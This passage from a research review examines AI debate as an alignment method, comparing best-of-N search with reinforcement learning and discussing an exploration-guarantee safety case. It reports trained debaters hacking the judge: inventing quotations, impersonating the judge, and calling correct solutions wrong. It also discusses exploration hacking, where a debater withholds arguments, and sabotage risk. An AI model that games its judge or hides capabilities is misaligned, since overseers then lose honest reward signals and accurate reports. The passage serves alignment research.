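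In the second task, unlike in ordinary debate, the critic must defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The researchers conclude that convincing the judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. They suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to give a clear learning signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict. They caution that the rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable, and they did not study the transcripts to find the cause. If they are right, a debater that loses while arguing for the truth may still have found a refutation, as in the logic debates where Gemini 1.5 Pro dismissed correct objections.

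The rules of these maths debates may add to the difficulty. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, but a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number. So even a judge that accepts the critic's objection must still work out the answer, which removes much of the benefit of having the critic point to a single error.

A rebuttal can partly make up for a weak judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading problems it had read correctly. When the proposer could reply, it used capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. The proposer was then almost as accurate as in debates with an unrestricted judge, where a rebuttal did not help. The benefit with a weak judge agrees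 with Arcadia Alignment's search results on code and grid puzzles, but not on Lean proofs.

### Comparing the results of search and training

Training can also fail to change a model at all. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a form of debate designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim where it predicts the estimator's error is largest, and the two repeat these steps until the claim is simple enough for a stronger language model to check.

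The prover barely changed from its starting point, and its reward stayed close to zero or below. The smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim. In the run with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But they also mention small models, short debates and noisy rewards, and in the main run they updated the prover only every fifth iteration, for at most 100 iterations. Because the prover changed so little, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when debaters do learn to win.

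The table sets these experiments beside the main ones on search.

| Study | Task | Optimisation | Winning | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden text | Search, up to best-of-32 | Rises, most for weaker models | Judge accuracy rises with persuasiveness, but partly because the models differ |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Hidden text and reasoning gap | Search, best-of-4 | May rise | No consistent change in judge accuracy |
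| Arcadia Alignment | Code, grid puzzles and Lean proofs | Search, proposer up to best-of-20 and critic up to best-of-10 | Rises for the side that searches | Proposer accuracy rises with a critic; no clear gain from a stronger one |
| Radhakrishnan | Hidden text | Search and 50 training steps | Rises with both | No clear change in judge accuracy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Hidden text | Two rounds of training on pairs | 31% to 67% against other checkpoints | Judge accuracy rises by 4 points |
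| Wells and colleagues | Maths | About 100 training steps | Critic increasingly dominates | Proposer accuracy rises, but the judge gets worse |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Maths | Long training run | Stays balanced with a word limit | Proposer accuracy peaks 2 points higher than with the judge alone |
| Guan and Hou | Story questions | About 100 iterations of training | Little change | No clear improvement |

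On hidden-text tasks, search and training give broadly similar results. Both make debaters much more persuasive but improve the judge's accuracy less, if at all. For both methods, the evidence that debaters quote more is stronger than the evidence that they reply better to their opponents. The similarity is less informative than it seems, because the only training study that found higher accuracy started from the outputs of a search.

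Optimising a proposer against a judge alone, whether by training or by search, can reduce accuracy, and a critic can help prevent this. The results differ on whether the critic must also improve. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from searching for stronger critiques, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concluded from preliminary runs with untrained critics that training both roles together is essential. Those untrained critics were separate models, so the runs isolate the effect of improving the critic less cleanly than the search experiments do.

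The amounts of optimisation in training and search are hard to compare, because a training step has no fixed equivalent in N and only a few of the studies report how far their models moved. Search is not always cheaper than training. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps of 512 debates each cost about $250. Arcadia Alignment's full search cost about twice that for a single question, although it used a much more expensive model.

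Training also produced forms of judge hacking that a small search would probably have missed. For impersonation to appear in 90% of the solutions chosen by best-of-16, the untrained model would have to use it in about one solution in seven, even if the selector always favoured it. Training can also carry a trick from one problem to the next. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than reward for correct answers did. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics.

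## What search results say about exploration in training

Arcadia Alignment wants to use search to decide which forms of debate to test with a full training run. The plan works only if results under search predict results under reinforcement learning. Few experiments compare the two directly, so the argument that they do relies mostly on reasoning about how the methods work.

### Why search might predict training

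Best-of-N and training both make an argument more likely when the judge rewards it. But best-of-N draws about as many samples as one training step, and training takes many steps. Arcadia Alignment raises this objection and replies that a training step changes the model only slightly, whereas search uses the winning sample immediately. In its experiments, search raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single update would, and ten samples were sometimes enough to produce judge hacking.

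An idealised calculation supports the reply. If a model learned to reproduce its own best-of-2 output perfectly and then ran best-of-2 again, the result would match best-of-4, because each of the two arguments would already be the better of two. Four such rounds would match best-of-16, and ten would match best-of-1,024. Search at a modest N would therefore approximate the early stages of training. However, the calculation assumes that the ranking of arguments stays fixed, and in debate training the ranking may shift because the opponent keeps changing.

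Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on single models that followed instructions. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave similar curves. Against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, the curves looked different. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further to reach the same proxy score, and its gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

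with $\ln d$ where the formula for best-of-n has $d$. So nobody can convert a value of N into an amount of training just by matching distances. Later work found over-optimisation in models trained directly on preferences too, but those models had no opponent either.

Arcadia Alignment infers that the slope of a search curve is more likely to carry over to training than its height, because accuracy may level off only because the search is too weak to raise it further. It adds that the correspondence between search and training is subtle with two players. Even if accuracy rises all the way to best-of-20, it could still peak and fall during a long training run.

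The few comparisons of search and training within debate give mixed results. Radhakrishnan found no clear gain in judge accuracy from either. But an unoptimised critic seemed to be enough in Arcadia Alignment's search and not in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' preliminary training runs. The different models and tasks may explain this, but it may also be that a proposer learns over thousands of updates which mistakes a fixed critic tends to overlook, which it cannot learn from a search on one question. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its search results with full training runs.

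### One refutation in a thousand

Best-of-N picks only among arguments the unchanged model produces, and it starts afresh on every question. Suppose a critic writes a valid refutation once in 1,000 attempts. With best-of-16, about 1.6% of debates will include a valid refutation among the drafts. In a training run with eight attempts at each of 10,000 similar questions, the critic will write about 80 valid refutations.

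Best-of-16 on the same 10,000 questions would produce about 160 refutations, twice as many. But search can use each refutation only in the debate where it appears, while training also changes how the critic approaches the next question.

If the 80 refutations all use one skill, such as trying the smallest input and calculating the answer, training can teach the critic to use that skill on every question. If each refutation instead depends on a fact specific to its question, like the sentence about the captain's fuel tanks, training reinforces the right argument on fewer than 1% of the questions and hardly helps on new ones.

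The judge must also reward the refutations. Suppose the critic's other attempts win half the time. Over 80 debates, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points. If refutations win 90% of the time, their 40-point advantage is about seven times the standard error, which gives training a clear signal. If they win 55% of the time, their 5-point advantage is smaller than the standard error.

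Even a useful skill may take a long time to spread. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, a single number sets the log-odds that the critic uses the skill. If the critic uses it with probability $p$ and gains an average extra reward of $\Delta$ when it does, the gradient on that number is

$$p(1-p)\Delta.$$

At $p=0.001$ the gradient is about 250 times weaker than at $p=0.5$. If a critic followed the gradient exactly, its use of the skill would rise from 0.1% of attempts to 50%, but slowly at first. Reaching 0.2% would take half of the total time, and reaching 1% would take nearly 90% of it. If the skill raised the critic's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, its overall win rate would by then have risen by only 0.4 points. A developer who saw such a flat curve might well conclude that training had finished. Practical training methods rescale their updates, so a rare skill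 may spread sooner than this.

Training could succeed where search has failed, contrary to Arcadia Alignment's claim that training can work only if search does. Researchers have not settled whether reinforcement learning can create arguments that the original model never samples.

Search results can also overstate how much training will help. If Bob quotes the decisive sentence in 5% of his attempts, best-of-16 includes it in more than half of his debates. Training on other stories may leave him at 5% on the next one, because he still has to find a different sentence in a different text. The gain under search came from making sixteen attempts at each new question, which a trained debater that writes one draft doesn't do.

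### Tricks that work on every question

The same arithmetic applies to a trick that fools the judge. If the critic produces it once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 can use it in at most 1.6% of debates, but it comes up about 80 times in training. It may then spread more easily than a refutation, because a trick doesn't depend on the question.

Suppose half of the proposer's solutions are wrong, and a critic that looks for counterexamples can compute one for 40% of those. The critic can then win at most an extra 20% of debates by finding counterexamples. A trick that wins an extra 30%, whether the solution is right or wrong, gets more reward, so training favours it. Arcadia Alignment calls this possibility "universal judge-hacking". It happened in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training runs, where proposers learned to impersonate the judge.

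A search can look for such tricks if it selects something that carries over between questions, as Reedi and colleagues' search over instructions did. This is how deceptive prompts could eventually take the lead. Best-of-N on each question would not have revealed that, because each debate would have started again from the original prompt.

Researchers could also measure directly what training rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework to measure which pressures make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. In debate, such measurements might separate a reward for correct arithmetic from a reward for confidently stating a contradiction. The stronger critique of the random-walk program, which contains a wrong sum, would count only towards the second.

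### Four explanations for a null result

Suppose 30% of a judge's verdicts are wrong and a larger search corrects a tenth of them. Accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, a gain that a small experiment could easily miss. The debaters may have sampled a refutation in only a tenth of the debates the judge had misjudged. Or they may have sampled one in all of them, but the selector chose it, or the judge accepted it, only a tenth of the time. These three cases produce the same accuracy but have different implications for training.

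A refutation may also have had little to correct, because the judge was already right or the search was already selecting a correct solution.

| Why more search did not help | What the sampled arguments would show | What it suggests about training |
|---|---|---|
| The debater sampled no refutation | Few or no valid refutations, even in a large pool | It may help if the debater can learn the skill on easier questions |
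| The selector passed over the refutation | Valid refutations in the pool, but few among the chosen arguments | It may help if the training reward favours refutations more than the selector did |
| The judge ignored the refutation | Valid refutations among the chosen arguments, but little change in the judge's score | It will probably not help until the judge or the presentation improves |
| No refutation was needed | Correct results before the extra search | The result says little about harder questions |

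In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, the search selects critiques by the judge's own score, so the second and third explanations are largely the same. If the judge ignores a refutation, it ranks that refutation poorly and the search discards it. Training on that judge's scores would have the same problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used a separate selector, so a weaker judge could ignore a refutation that the selector had ranked first. They say their study provides no direct evidence about debate as a training method, although they think it sensible to first test debate without training.

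The first and last explanations probably both contribute to Arcadia Alignment's null result for stronger critics, since the critic found no counterexample on the factory problem and the proposer often had little room to improve. Arcadia Alignment suggests trying harder questions or much more search by the proposer. Either change would create more errors for a critic to catch, but it would not show whether the critic had failed to find refutations or the judge had failed to reward them.

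### Checking every sampled critique

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking every sampled critique against the truth, including the ones the search rejects. For a program, software would extract each input that the critique names and run both the proposer's program and a correct one on it. If the outputs differ, the input shows that the proposer's program is wrong.

The check should record separately whether the critique states the right output. The stronger critique of the random-walk program contained a real counterexample but calculated its output incorrectly, while the critique of the factory program contained no real counterexample. The judge's score alone can't distinguish these two cases.

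Other tasks need different checks. On a grid puzzle, software can check the cells a critique disputes against the correct grid. For a Lean proof, it can compile the proof and test whether the disputed step is the one that fails. For a story, people would first have to mark the decisive lines, and software could then search every draft for them.

Arcadia Alignment's method would make this fairly cheap, because it already generates a pool of critiques and reweights them for each size of search. Rank the $K$ critiques of a wrong solution from 1, the least damaging according to the judge, to $K$, the most damaging. Let $v_r$ be 1 if the critique at rank $r$ contains a valid refutation and 0 otherwise. A best-of-$m$ critic then uses a valid refutation with probability

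$$V(m)=\sum_{r=1}^{K}\left[\left(\frac{r}{K}\right)^m-\left(\frac{r-1}{K}\right)^m\right]v_r.$$

Suppose five of 50 critiques contain valid refutations. A critic that doesn't search uses one of the five 10% of the time. If the judge ranks those five as the most damaging, best-of-10 raises that rate to 65%. If the judge ranks them 21st to 25th, counting from the least damaging, best-of-10 cuts it to less than 0.1%. If the pool contains no valid refutations, the critic never uses one, however many critiques it samples. Proposer accuracy might stay flat in all of these cases.

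Researchers would also need to know how much a valid refutation changes the judge's score, and how often the search selects a false refutation of a correct solution. The ten code questions have 50 solutions each, and each solution has 50 critiques, for a total of 25,000 critiques. Running programs on that many inputs takes little compute compared with generating the text.

None of Khan's team, Kenton and Siegel's team, or Arcadia Alignment reports such a check. Khan's team analysed finished transcripts, while Arcadia Alignment compared critiques qualitatively and published a few of them. McAleese and colleagues came closest outside debate. Their contractors rated critiques against known bugs, which shows how often the chosen critiques were right but not how many good critiques the search discarded.

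### What the debate safety case assumes

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Their case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is trained through debate to be honest. They write that debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input would together solve outer alignment, the problem of training a system towards the right objective.

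An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model is not missing out on a large reward because it left some strategies untried. The safety case needs this evidence to show that training has gone beyond a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater, and reached an approximate global one, where no other policy would help either debater much. A policy covers the debater's behaviour in every debate, but best-of-N tests only whether a debater could have done better on one question with a few more attempts.

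Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main obstacle to reaching the global equilibrium. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument because it wants to keep it from people. They call their judgement about the main obstacle "mostly a hunch" and say they have no good evidence against the other possibility, that the training algorithm gets stuck. A refutation that a debater writes once in 1,000 attempts is a case of the algorithm getting stuck, since the debater isn't hiding anything.

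Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time. Algorithms can quickly solve games in which one player commits to a move and the other responds if a table can list every option, but no table could list every possible argument in a debate. Models also learn many things from large numbers of examples, and Buhl and colleagues worry that turning such knowledge into explicit deductions might require enormous trees of argument.

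The safety case can tolerate some missed refutations because it assumes a low-stakes setting, in which the agent would have to take several bad actions to cause serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, sabotage requires at least five bad ones, and errors occur independently. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.4%. If debate training never discovered one type of refutation and the error rate were 1%, the chance would be 97%. Errors missed for the same reason may also cluster on the same kind of task, so assuming independence could understate the risk.

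Buhl and colleagues propose best-of-n as one way to detect such gaps. Developers would sample repeatedly from a model they trust and measure how much its reward rises with a larger n. This would give a lower bound on how much exploration the new model should manage with more training. For example, a trusted debater might win 50% of its debates with one draft and 70% with sixteen. If the newly trained debater wins only 60% against the same opponents, it has missed something that a modest search can find.

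The test is much less informative when the new debater beats the trusted one. Sixteen samples would rarely contain a one-in-1,000 refutation, so both models could be missing it. The trusted model may also be weaker than the new one and unable to produce the most important arguments.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest freezing one debater, Alice, and training her opponent, Bob, for longer. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Arcadia Alignment's stronger critics are a small version of this test, since they search for attacks on a fixed set of solutions. But if Alice and Bob are copies of one model, both might avoid the same arguments, and Alice's reward would stay high even if she was holding back.

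Other proposals include training a model to predict the returns to further exploration, and testing countermeasures on models built to hold back deliberately. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect to need new techniques that examine a model's internal workings. They are optimistic about this research because an exploration guarantee has a clear objective, the debate reward, and doesn't require a definition of scheming. Still, they describe the lack of robust guarantees as "a major gap".

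A guarantee would also depend on the quality of the judge. Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration does not necessarily improve outcomes if the reward function is bad. The critics trained on maths problems discovered strategies that earned more reward, including calling correct solutions wrong.
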